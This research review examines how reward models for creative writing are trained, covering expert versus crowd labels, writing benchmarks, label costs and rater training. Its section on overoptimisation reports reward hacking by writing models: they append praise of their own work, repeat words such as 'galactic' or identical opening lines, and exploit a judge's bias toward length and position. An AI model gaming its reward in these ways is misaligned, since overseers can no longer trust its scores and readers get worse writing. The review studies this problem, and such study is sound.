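The researchers recruited both the editors and the nine judges through mailing lists of American creative writing programmes. If these programmes teach a common style, an editor and a judge might agree because they had learned the same rules. One editor objected to the phrase "seem to" as "something many writing teachers have told me to avoid". The researchers also gave the editors example edits for each of seven categories before they started, which may have made their edits more uniform. The editors used an eighth category,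 "Other", for only 10 of their 8,035 edits.

These data can't separate shared quality from the taste of one group. The highest-scoring revisions came first for both marketing copy and fiction, which suggests that the model's preferences are not confined to literary prose, but the judges for both were writers from the same kind of programme. The only labels from outside the group are the votes in LM Arena. The model's 51.0% accuracy on those votes could mean that it had learned a taste the voters don't share, or that the votes are noisy.

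Style Mimic doesn't settle this either. Its imitators appear to be the 28 writers described in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 27 of whom had attended or were attending such programmes. Prize-winning authors attended them too. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon list Jhumpa Lahiri, Ocean Vuong and Jesmyn Ward among the graduates of the programmes where they recruited their own experts. A preference for prize-winning prose may therefore be partly a preference for what these programmes teach.

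A developer who likes the prose of these programmes still has good reason to hire their graduates as judges. But testing whether the model has learned good writing in a broader sense would require judges with different training, such as newspaper editors, genre novelists or writers from another country. The 2024 paper recommends recruiting people from other cultural backgrounds and writing traditions.

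### Reputation as a substitute for judgement

Two of the benchmark's five parts assume that an acclaimed author's text is better, and the training data for a later version of the model relies on the same assumption. Chakrabarty and colleagues recognised that a model trained only on edited AI text wouldn't have learned to score excellent human prose. They added 180 paragraphs that no expert had rated: 100 by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 by creative writing students who had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5.

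The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Language models given a 30-word outline had medians of 4.8 to 6.6. With outlines of 150 to 200 words, the best of them reached about 7.0, while students given the same outlines reached 8.6. The authors conclude that language models are far behind trained writers. That may have been true of the models they tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, but the scores are weak evidence for it. All the purely human-written text in the training data had a score of at least 7.5, so training favoured high scores for human prose, whatever its quality.

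Reputation is attractive as a label because it is free. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses it to tune the criteria of an AI judge of fiction, with examples from public-domain books and the author's real continuation of each story as the expert reference. This is a sensible way to counter AI judges' bias toward AI prose. But it treats everything in a published book as equally good, so it can't replace an editor's judgement that one chapter works and another doesn't.

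### From paragraphs to whole stories

The Writing Quality Reward Model learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so it could not learn about plot. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,133 sets of four stories, most of them entirely AI-written. It picked the best story in 24.0% of the sets, when guessing would give 25%. On the sets where the main difference was coherence, the figure was 16.6%, which is too low to be due to chance.

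That result sounds worse than it is. Four language models voted on most of the sets before people checked the outcome, so the labels partly reflect the preferences of AI judges. A model trained on edits that cut AI mannerisms might systematically disagree with such judges, which could push its accuracy below chance. Several general-purpose reward models also scored below 25%. But the test gives no evidence that a model trained on edited paragraphs can judge a whole story.

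Xia and colleagues' own model, StoryReward, reached 75.0%, but expert judgements played little part in its training. Its roughly 100,000 pairs came from readership figures, AI rewrites of human stories and choices made by language models. The rewrite pairs again relied on the assumption that the human original was better, which the researchers checked on 20 examples.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) relied more on experts in *Rewarding Creativity*. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations for training and another 500 for testing. Each pair came with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, so the screenwriters could judge whether a continuation fitted the story.

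Li and colleagues trained a reward model that writes an analysis of both continuations before it names the better one. The screenwriters gave no reasons for their training labels, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, write analyses of the pairs. They kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini chose the same continuation as the screenwriter, regardless of which it read first, and trained the reward model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, with a reward of +1 for naming the screenwriter's choice and −1 for naming the other. This stage also included pairs on which several language models had agreed.

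| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters on 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' model, both stages | 68.3% |
| Li and colleagues' model, first stage only | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without special training | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 60.0% |
| Standard Bradley–Terry reward model | 54.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the trained model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is probably real but not large. Newer general models may have caught up. The test pairs were chosen to differ in qualities such as dialogue and pacing, which should make them easier to judge than two typical drafts.

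It is uncertain how much the model learned from the screenwriters. Its analyses imitate Gemini's reasoning on pairs where Gemini already agreed with the screenwriters. According to an appendix, language models annotated the preference data used for training, which is hard to reconcile with the 4,000 pairs described in the main text. The paper doesn't report how many screenwriters there were or how often they agreed. Without the agreement rate, readers can't tell whether the model's 68.3% accuracy is close to the highest achievable or far below it.

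The standard reward model's 54.1% is hardly better than chance, and Li and colleagues take its failure as evidence that a reward model for stories should explain its judgements. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar gap on pairs matched for grammar, accuracy and length, where standard reward models averaged 52.7% and ones that reason in writing averaged 81.8%. But in LitBench, the test based on Reddit votes, a standard model did as well as any, and another model became less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), too, a reasoning model was less accurate than a standard one on some benchmarks. Reasoning therefore doesn't consistently make reward models more accurate, and a weak baseline may account for some of the gap in Li and colleagues' results.

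Li and colleagues also used their reward model to train a writing model. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred its stories 59.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.4% of the time, with ties in the rest. It also beat an otherwise identical writing model trained with the standard reward model in 62.7% of comparisons. This is a stronger result than agreement on preference pairs, because people judged the finished stories. But Li and colleagues don't say that these annotators were screenwriters, so the result doesn't show whether the experts whose judgements the reward model was meant to learn would have made the same choices.

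## Whether expert labels lead to better writing than crowd labels

A reward model trained on experts' labels can improve AI drafts, as judged by similar experts. A developer deciding whom to hire also needs to know whether a crowd's labels would have done as well for the same money. No published study appears to have tested this directly for writing. A direct test would train one writing model on experts' labels and an otherwise identical one on a crowd's, then compare their texts. The existing evidence is indirect.

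### What a fair test would need

Experts and crowd workers would have to label the same preference pairs. In Marco and colleagues' study, experts and lay readers read different stories, so it was hard to tell whether their tastes differed or only the stories did. Some of the pairs should consist of two drafts by the writing model, because a reward model trained only on human text paired with AI text may learn little more than how to tell them apart.

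The two groups also need equal budgets, which buy different numbers of labels. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, paid experts $7.50 for each judgement of quality and general readers about $15 an hour. If a general reader needs six minutes to compare two excerpts and explain the choice, that label costs $1.50, so one expert label costs as much as five crowd labels. If we treat that study's kappas (0.41 for experts and 0.08 for general readers) as rough reliabilities, the average of five general readers' labels has a reliability of 0.30, and it would take eight general readers to match one expert. At these prices, expert labels are more reliable for the same money, but they measure the taste of experts.

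The training should be identical in both arms, with the same starting models and the same penalty for drifting from the original writing model. If the developer tunes any settings, they should do so separately for each arm, using spare labels from that arm's raters.

The judges of the finished texts should include both experts and crowd workers, should not have supplied any training labels, and should not know which model wrote each text. Ziegler and colleagues warned that training rewards a writing model for exploiting quirks in how its raters judge. If the same raters judged the final test, they would favour texts that exploit those quirks.

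The results could fall into several patterns:

| Experts prefer the text trained on | General readers prefer the text trained on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| expert labels | expert labels | experts' labels say more about qualities that both groups like |
| expert labels | crowd labels | the groups have different tastes, and each reward model learned its own |
| crowd labels | crowd labels | the crowd's labels were the better guide for everyone, perhaps because there were more of them |

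This experiment would not be expensive, as the raters' pay would total roughly $22,000. That covers 1,000 expert labels, crowd labels for the same sum, and new judges at the rates above. If readers choose one model's texts 55% of the time, about 800 judgements from each group give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

OpenAI's second group of summary raters, whom the researchers supervised more closely, agreed with the researchers far more often than the first group had. This is only loosely similar to comparing experts with a crowd, because neither group consisted of professional writers.

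### How well one group's labels predict the other's choices

A reward model trained on one group's labels seems to predict another group's choices poorly, though there is little evidence. The Writing Quality Reward Model, which learned from trained writers' edits, predicted crowd votes no better than chance.

In the copyrighted-books study, experts judged the human excerpt better written than the prompted AI one in about 73% of their choices, while general readers did so in only 43% of theirs. A reward model that learned from the experts to always pick the human excerpt would therefore do worse than a coin toss at predicting the general readers' choices.

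A reward model that predicts the crowd's choices poorly could still lead to text the crowd likes. If the voters agreed with each other as little as the general readers in that study did, even a perfect model of their common taste could match at most about 65% of their choices. Many pairs would be nearly tied for them, and a model can get those pairs wrong while still steering the writing model towards text they would clearly prefer. Only the direct test could show whether it does.

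### WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, can help answer this question because trained raters labelled it and its pairs leave little to judge except the writing. It has 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, which range from poems to advertising copy, and 20 language models wrote five answers to each. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers because they had bad grammar, contained factual errors or did not follow the request.

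The researchers hired 11 raters through a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese. The raters did not have to be professional writers or editors, but each had to pass a test in criticising sample texts and complete eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples with agreed answers and group discussion of disagreements. They then scored texts from 0 ("elementary") to 3 ("creative").

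A pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text and the scores were at least one point apart. The second rule probably removed most of the disagreement. If two raters score one text a point higher and the third scores the other a point higher, the average gap is only a third of a point, which would exclude the pair if the rule applies to average scores. The remaining pairs mostly have a clear winner, at least to people who have just spent a day learning the same scoring system. A developer choosing between two decent drafts will often face the kind of pair that these rules excluded.

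Standard reward models averaged 52.7% on this benchmark, which is poor because clear-cut pairs should be easy to predict. But the average covers only four models, and one of them, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Two others have identical English scores to one decimal place in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The best model reached 62.6% on the English pairs.

Of the three reward models that reason in writing before they choose, only the best scored 81.8%, and only on the English pairs. The three average about 65% across both languages, and one of them scored 50.3% in Chinese. General language models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than those that don't. So one reasoning model predicted these raters well, but the results don't show that reasoning was the cause.

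Length may also have affected the results, although the researchers matched the pairs for it. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the matching must have been loose.

The benchmark's main limitation here is that no crowd labelled its pairs. It can show that existing reward models fail to predict what a few trained raters like, but not whether training on such raters' labels would produce better writing than training on a crowd's.

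The story benchmark by Xia and colleagues is even less suited to comparing expert and crowd raters, because AI judges labelled the stories first. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly (an average Kendall's tau below 0.6, which means that two models on average put less than about 80% of the pairs in the same order). Otherwise people only checked the models' choice, and they are likely to have accepted some choices that they wouldn't have made themselves.

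### Both groups as judges of the same texts

The copyrighted-books study did not train a reward model, but it showed experts and crowd raters the same texts before and after a large change in how the AI wrote. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, three trained writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the new excerpt. Each writer and model wrote up to 450 words.

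The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. The training data excluded the original passages that the writers had to imitate.

The readers judged the pairs without knowing who had written what. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. The table shows how often they chose the AI text. The figures for prompted AI were calculated from the published odds ratios.

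| AI text and question | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues overstate the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI when they call it six- to eight-fold. The experts chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the AI one, by the same conversion that gives the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports 82.7%, higher than the 73% here, probably because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, and majorities favour the preferred side more often than single votes do.

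Fine-tuning raised the AI's share in both groups and narrowed the gap between them on quality from 30 points to 12. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted texts covered 50 authors and came from three different models. Still, the experts' opinion of the AI text improved greatly, and the fine-tuning used no preference labels. A developer with a fixed budget might improve a model's writing more by spending it on good books to train on than on labels from either experts or crowd workers.

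The experts also agreed with one another more about quality after fine-tuning (kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67), while the general readers still hardly agreed (0.08 and 0.12). A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If the experts had agreed earlier only because they all disliked the usual AI mannerisms, their agreement should have fallen once the mannerisms were gone, so they seem to have shared some other standard as well. However, each fine-tuned model wrote a single excerpt, which appeared in three pairs, so one very good or very bad excerpt could produce agreement on all three.

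General readers' agreement on style rose from 0.10 to 0.26. They may find it easier to agree when they have an original to compare with than when they have to decide for themselves what good writing is.

### What readers find engaging

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied AI fiction, and Time magazine reported on their study in August 2026 under the headline *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging*. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), the 1,682 participants in the main experiment rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones.

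*Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, reports that each participant read one story and was told, truthfully or not, whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Ratings were about 3% higher when people believed that the author was human. This effect is half the size of the difference in quality ratings, so revealing which texts were AI-written could easily distort a test's result.

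The experiment used only six stories. With 1,682 readers, the average rating of each story is precise, but six different stories might have given a different result. The human stories may have been weak examples, or the AI ones unusually good, and adding more readers wouldn't fix this. Comparing human and AI fiction in general requires many stories.

The copyrighted-books study had far more texts and a similar result for general readers. So did a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, in which more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI passages. These results suggest that, in short pieces, many general readers like AI prose at least as much as the human prose they were shown.

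Ordinary readers' preference for this writing isn't an independent check on its quality, because developers have trained many language models on the preferences of ordinary raters. Cameron Jones, a psychologist quoted by Il Foglio, says the models learn to be "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". If ordinary readers like the result, that partly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show how the models would write if they had been trained on someone else's labels.

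In the Villanova study, *Bot or not*, people who said they knew a lot about fiction were no better at telling AI stories from human ones, while those who said they knew a lot about AI were. Spotting AI text is a different skill from judging prose, but a developer who wants expert raters should probably test them instead of asking whether they read a lot.

### Whose verdict counts

If experts and general readers disagree about which of two texts is better, the answer depends on which group the text is for. But the reason they disagree also matters, because two common explanations lead to opposite advice about labels.

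Experts may notice faults that other readers feel but cannot name, just as someone at a concert may find the choir dull without realising that the altos are flat. Expert labels would then be a more precise measure of something everyone cares about, and a writing model trained on them would please general readers too, even though those readers would have given different labels.

The reasons people give for their choices fit this account. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, lay judges mostly praised flow and clarity, or said that a passage had moved them without explaining how. Experts pointed to the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, or how a sentence's syntax served its meaning. The effects of fine-tuning may also support this account. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that experts had penalised, and general readers liked the result more as well, but it changed so much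 else that removing the clichés may have contributed little to their preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for only 16% of the link between how detectable a prompted AI text was and how much experts disliked it.

The more confident the detector was that an AI had written an excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it. General readers did not penalise such excerpts, and showed no sign of being bothered by the faults in the prompted text. These faults may become annoying only with exposure. A reader may enjoy an AI metaphor the first time, but tire of such metaphors after reading hundreds of student stories or chatbot answers. If so, the experts' labels would predict what general readers will think in a year. Researchers could test this by having the same general readers judge the same pairs again after months of reading AI prose, but none of these studies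 did so.

The second explanation is that experts have the taste of a professional group, which other readers have no reason to come to share. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites the critic Mark McGurl, who traced how American creative writing programmes moved from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. McGurl argues that such principles reflect changing beliefs about identity, class and work. A reward model trained on graduates' labels in 1955 might have learned rather different preferences from one trained in 1975, though both groups of raters would have thought they were judging quality.

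The group is also influential enough to confirm its own standards. Of the 20 young fiction writers whom *The New Yorker* chose in 2010 as central to their generation, 17 had degrees from these programmes. High agreement among experts can't show which of the two explanations is right, because experts would agree just as well if they shared a trained taste as if they were all good at recognising quality.

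It would help to know whether experts find the same faults when they read closely. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark which phrases in passages were original and which did not fit their context. About three writers judged each phrase. One phrase they marked as not fitting came from GPT-5's description of a character saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

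The writers' agreement looks high, at 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for fit, but this version of kappa assumes that chance agreement is 50%. The writers marked only 7% of phrases as original and 8% as out of place, and people marking phrases at random at those rates would score about 0.74 and 0.71. Saakyan and colleagues chose this measure because ordinary kappa works poorly when one answer is so common. That is a fair concern, but their choice makes it hard to see how seldom the writers picked out the same phrases. So experts can agree on which passage is better and still disagree about where the faults are. This counts against the idea that they all perceive the same flaws, but doesn't refute it, since a bad passage may have many flaws and each reader may mark different ones.

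Some experts lost confidence in their verdicts when they found out what they had chosen. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* includes interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to think that the value of writing lies in the author's process and intention instead of the finished text. If they care about process and intention, a reward model can't learn that preference from them, because its input contains only the text.

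Both explanations are probably true of some texts. Stale metaphors and needless explanation look like faults that many readers would learn to see, while a preference for restraint over lush description looks more like taste. The distinction hardly matters to a literary magazine, whose goal is its editors' approval. But a company that writes for the general public should check that general readers prefer the text produced using expert labels before it pays five times as much per label.

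## What happens when writing is optimised hard against a reward model

A reward model can predict readers' choices fairly well and still lead to bad writing. Developers measure its accuracy on ordinary texts, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour the unusual texts that score highest. A text may score very highly because readers would love it or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising harder produces more texts of both kinds.

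### What best-of-N gains when nothing goes wrong

Suppose that the scores of a writing model's drafts and one reader's liking for them both follow normal distributions, and that liking rises in a straight line with the score, with correlation r. Best-of-N then raises the reader's liking, in standard deviations, by

average gain = r × (expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

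The table compares a pooled reward model, whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how much the reader likes a draft, and a single-rater model, whose correlation is 0.7. Given two random drafts, the pooled model would pick the one this reader likes better 63% of the time, and the single-rater model 75% (0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation).

| Drafts (N) | Expected highest draw | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.7 | Difference |
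|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

The single-rater model's lead grows with the number of drafts, N, because the gain from choosing the top-scoring draft is proportional to r. With 1,000 drafts, the pooled model picks one that the reader would place in the top 10%, while the single-rater model picks one in the top 1.2%. The pooled model would need about 1,100 drafts to match the single-rater model's pick from 20. However, the single-rater model's correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, and an optimistic one given the doubts about the personal models in *LiteraryTaste*.

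Both models overestimate the drafts they select. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts scores 3.24 standard deviations above average, but the reader's liking rises by much less. Under these assumptions, though, searching through more drafts never does any harm.

### When liking falls as the score rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that how much raters like the writing always rises with the reward model's score if the model's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to how much raters like it. If raters like the writing less as the score rises, the errors must fail at least one of those conditions.

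Rare, large errors are enough to make hard optimisation produce worse writing. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains something that the reward model badly overrates, such as a page of solemn but meaningless dialogue. The model scores that draft 5 standard deviations above average, but the reader likes it 2 standard deviations less than the average draft. Only about one random pair in 500 includes such a draft, so the error lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. But a set of 1,000 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one, which will almost certainly get the highest score. If the correlation between score and liking (r) is 0.7 for all the other drafts, choosing the highest-scoring draft raises liking by an average of 1.24 standard deviations with 20 drafts and 1.40 with 100, but lowers it by 0.43 with 1,000.

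Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and watched what happened to the stand-in's score. For best-of-N, it followed

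stand-in's score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the output from the original model's, α is the early benefit per unit of d, and β is the rate at which errors reduce that benefit. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The score fell less with more labels or a larger reward model.

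They blame the fall mainly on texts unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also happens when a model is trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length does not fix it.

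In *Writing-Zero*, a creative writing model trained against a standard reward model learned to append explanations and praise of its own work. These additions made up 22% of its average output, but under 5% when the model was trained with a judge that compared pairs of texts.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a writing model on the LitBench reward model, which predicts Reddit votes on stories. The writing model's reward kept rising during the 200 training steps, but its score on a separate benchmark, marked out of 100 by another language model, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. Some of that drop may be chance, since the peak is the highest of several measurements. But by the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's private reasoning also named the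 Reddit forum behind the prompts 59% of the time, up from 1%.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse writer

The most detailed study of this problem in creative writing is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026). Raychev and colleagues first trained a reference judge on 21,000 of LitBench's story pairs. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. They then used it to label other pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges on those labels. Each judge is a reward model that picks the better of two stories instead of scoring each one.

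The researchers then used each smaller judge to train a writing model. The model wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made stories like it more likely. The researchers regularly had the reference judge compare the model's stories with those from other training stages and runs, and turned the results into Elo ratings.

Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing matched the reference judge's labels more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated writing model in seven of eight settings. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the gap. But the same pattern appeared within a single judge's training, where an earlier version that matched 79.2% of the labels trained a better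 writing model than a later version that matched 82.3%.

One run clearly shows overoptimisation. Over 140 training steps, the writing model's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502. A fall of that size means the reference judge would choose the earlier stories over the later ones about 85% of the time.

No people read these stories, so the study shows only that a judge can stop matching the standard it was trained to imitate. The reference judge is also a reward model, trained on votes for human stories, and it may misjudge stories that a writing model has optimised. When Fein and colleagues tested their own vote-trained reward model on AI stories, readers chose its highest-scoring story over its lowest-scoring one only 57% of the time. Raychev and colleagues also had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories,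 one from each kind of training. It chose the story from verdict-only training in 42 pairs, which is no evidence for either kind.

At the peak of one verdict-only run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. The reference judge could still rate them highly because it judged only two at a time, but a person who read ten of them would notice the repetition.

### How the number of raters changes the risk

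One rater can supply only a limited number of labels, and a reward model trained on few labels has more errors for a search to find. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much this matters. In their theory, the largest possible gain from M comparisons is proportional to

√ln(1 + 2pM)

where p is the share of the labelled texts that are relevant to a given request. This grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, again with a large reward model in place of people, the highest gain grew roughly as the theory predicts. The pattern held even when a third of the labels were wrong. The requests were general ones, including code and mathematics, so fiction may behave differently.

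Under the formula, LitBench's 44,000 or so labels raise the limit by roughly 22% if p is 1, or 49% if p is 0.01, compared with 1,000 labels from one person. But that gain is in how much the crowd likes the writing. If readers' ratings correlate at only 0.14 with one another, the crowd's taste correlates with one reader's stable taste at about 0.45, as calculated earlier. That reader would get less than half of the gain, so the single rater's labels would be the better choice. In a like-minded group, where the group's taste correlates with one reader's stable taste at 0.76, either set of labels could be better.

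This assumes that 1,000 labels are enough for a reward model to work at all. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Newer language models can probably learn from fewer.

Pooling brings a different risk, because training can turn a small average preference into a nearly universal style. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, each text's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example of three stories, the compromise scored 0.2 points more than each of the other two. If the model starts out writing each kind a third of the time and β is 0.05, it ends up writing the compromise 96% of the time, even though readers preferred the compromise in only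 55% of comparisons. With β at 1, it would write the compromise 38% of the time.

Optimising against a single-rater reward model concentrates the output in the same way, but on a style that the rater prefers, so different raters would get different styles.

### Sameness of style after preference training

Language models do write more uniformly after developers train them to be assistants. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four successive versions of one model, OLMo 32B, continue the openings of published stories. They used a second model to represent each continuation's style as a list of numbers, and measured how much these varied between stories. For openings from *The New Yorker*, with the variation among the human originals set to 1, the results were:

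| Version of the model | Variation in style |
|---|---|
| Before any such training | 6.03 |
| After training on example answers | 0.84 |
| After training on preference pairs | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.52 |

Most of the fall in stylistic variation came before preference training, and some of it was probably welcome, since the original model's style varied six times as much as the human writers'. Preference training then removed about 40% of the remaining variation. It had a bigger effect on repeated attempts at one story. Across five continuations of the same opening, variation fell to 83% of the original model's after training on example answers, and to 37–43% after the later stages. A developer using best-of-N would therefore have less variety to choose from.

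The final model also wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or an amateur one, although the human originals differed greatly. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether readers notice any of this, and they did not identify what in the training caused it.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories without suggesting a subject. Just over half of the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and 26.5% contained the name "Elias", which was about 900 times as common as in published novels. At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. They then searched the public training data of OLMo 3, which is from the same family as one of the four models. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used as example answers, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9%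 of those used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the habit comes from the later stages of training, but even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, and Hamilton and Mimno do not settle on a cause.

Training data, as well as the training method, affects how much variety a model's output loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same stages with different data, and found that they lost different amounts of variety. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that training made two small models' stories 7% to 25% more predictable, word by word. When the same models judged pairs of stories, training hardly increased how often they chose the more predictable one, but it made their choices depend more on length and on which story came first. A writing model could exploit both of these weaknesses.

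None of these studies compares pooled with single-rater training, so they don't show how much of the sameness comes from pooling.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising drift gave no better results than stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance from the original model. A short search may be enough for writing, since the trial in which writers preferred the highest-scoring revisions used only 20 revisions per draft. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a developer with labels from one rater should stop sooner than one with labels from a crowd.

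A tight limit also holds back improvement. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty weights from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest penalty gave the highest rating from the reference judge. Those runs may have been too short for ratings to start falling, and the reference judge may have overrated the writing. A developer can find the right stopping point only by showing real readers texts from several stages of training.

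Another remedy is to collect fresh labels on the writing model's new output and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that spreading the same total drift over k rounds would reduce the damage from errors by an amount proportional to ln k. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then reduce the damage by the same amount, but every round needs new labels. Providing them is hard on a single rater, and Gwern kept finding new faults over 23 rounds of rating folk tunes.

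Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining a reward model would make it harder to exploit. The reward model was based on psychologists' labels and scored a model that plays a counsellor. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed a fault that the counsellor model had learned to exploit. The new reward model was no harder to exploit, and most of the faults that appeared were different from the earlier ones. The researchers chose the preferred replies using the old reward model's scores, and no psychologist labelled the new pairs, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of fresh human judgements.

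Their own remedy worked better. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the writing model's latest texts and looks for faults that seem to raise the reward model's scores. It describes each fault in a sentence or two, and any later text with that fault loses half a point. For fiction, the penalties covered sentimental epilogues that go on too long and villains who change their minds at once. The final benchmark score was 60.5, compared with 54.8 without penalties. The same language model wrote the penalties and marked the benchmark, so human readers might see a smaller improvement.

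*RLMR* (2025) combined a writing reward model with a check that the text met the request's explicit requirements. People judged 200 samples and found that the combination did better than the writing reward model alone, both at following instructions and in content quality.

A developer can also train several reward models and count a text as good only if all of them score it highly. This removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues write in the title of their paper that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

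If each reward model were trained on a different rater's judgements, requiring them all to agree would also favour the compromise story again, the only one of the three that no group of readers ranked last. Training them all on different samples of one reader's labels would avoid that, but they would overlook the same things as that reader.

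## Raising agreement with written criteria, training and discussion

A developer can also try to reduce disagreement before training a reward model. Raters can work from a rubric, practise on texts that experts have already marked, explain their choices in writing, or discuss the pairs they dispute. Each label carries more information about what raters like if these measures remove rater error, but the labels start to measure something other than what they like if the measures remove the influence of taste.

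### What training does to essay raters

Examination boards have trained essay raters for decades. Trainees usually study a rubric, read sample essays for each score, and mark practice essays until their scores are close enough to those of experienced raters.

Attali (2016), in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, tested a very short form of rater training. He hired 48 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, none with much experience of grading. In about half an hour of training, each scored 20 student essays from 1 to 6 and learned the correct score after each one. Eighteen scored accurately enough to continue, and 14 of them went on to score 100 more essays without feedback. Attali compared them with 16 raters who had been scoring such essays for at least nine months.

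The median correlation with the experienced raters' average was 0.77 for the new raters and 0.88 for the experienced raters, whose own scores were part of that average. The two groups' scores predicted about equally well how the same students did on a second essay.

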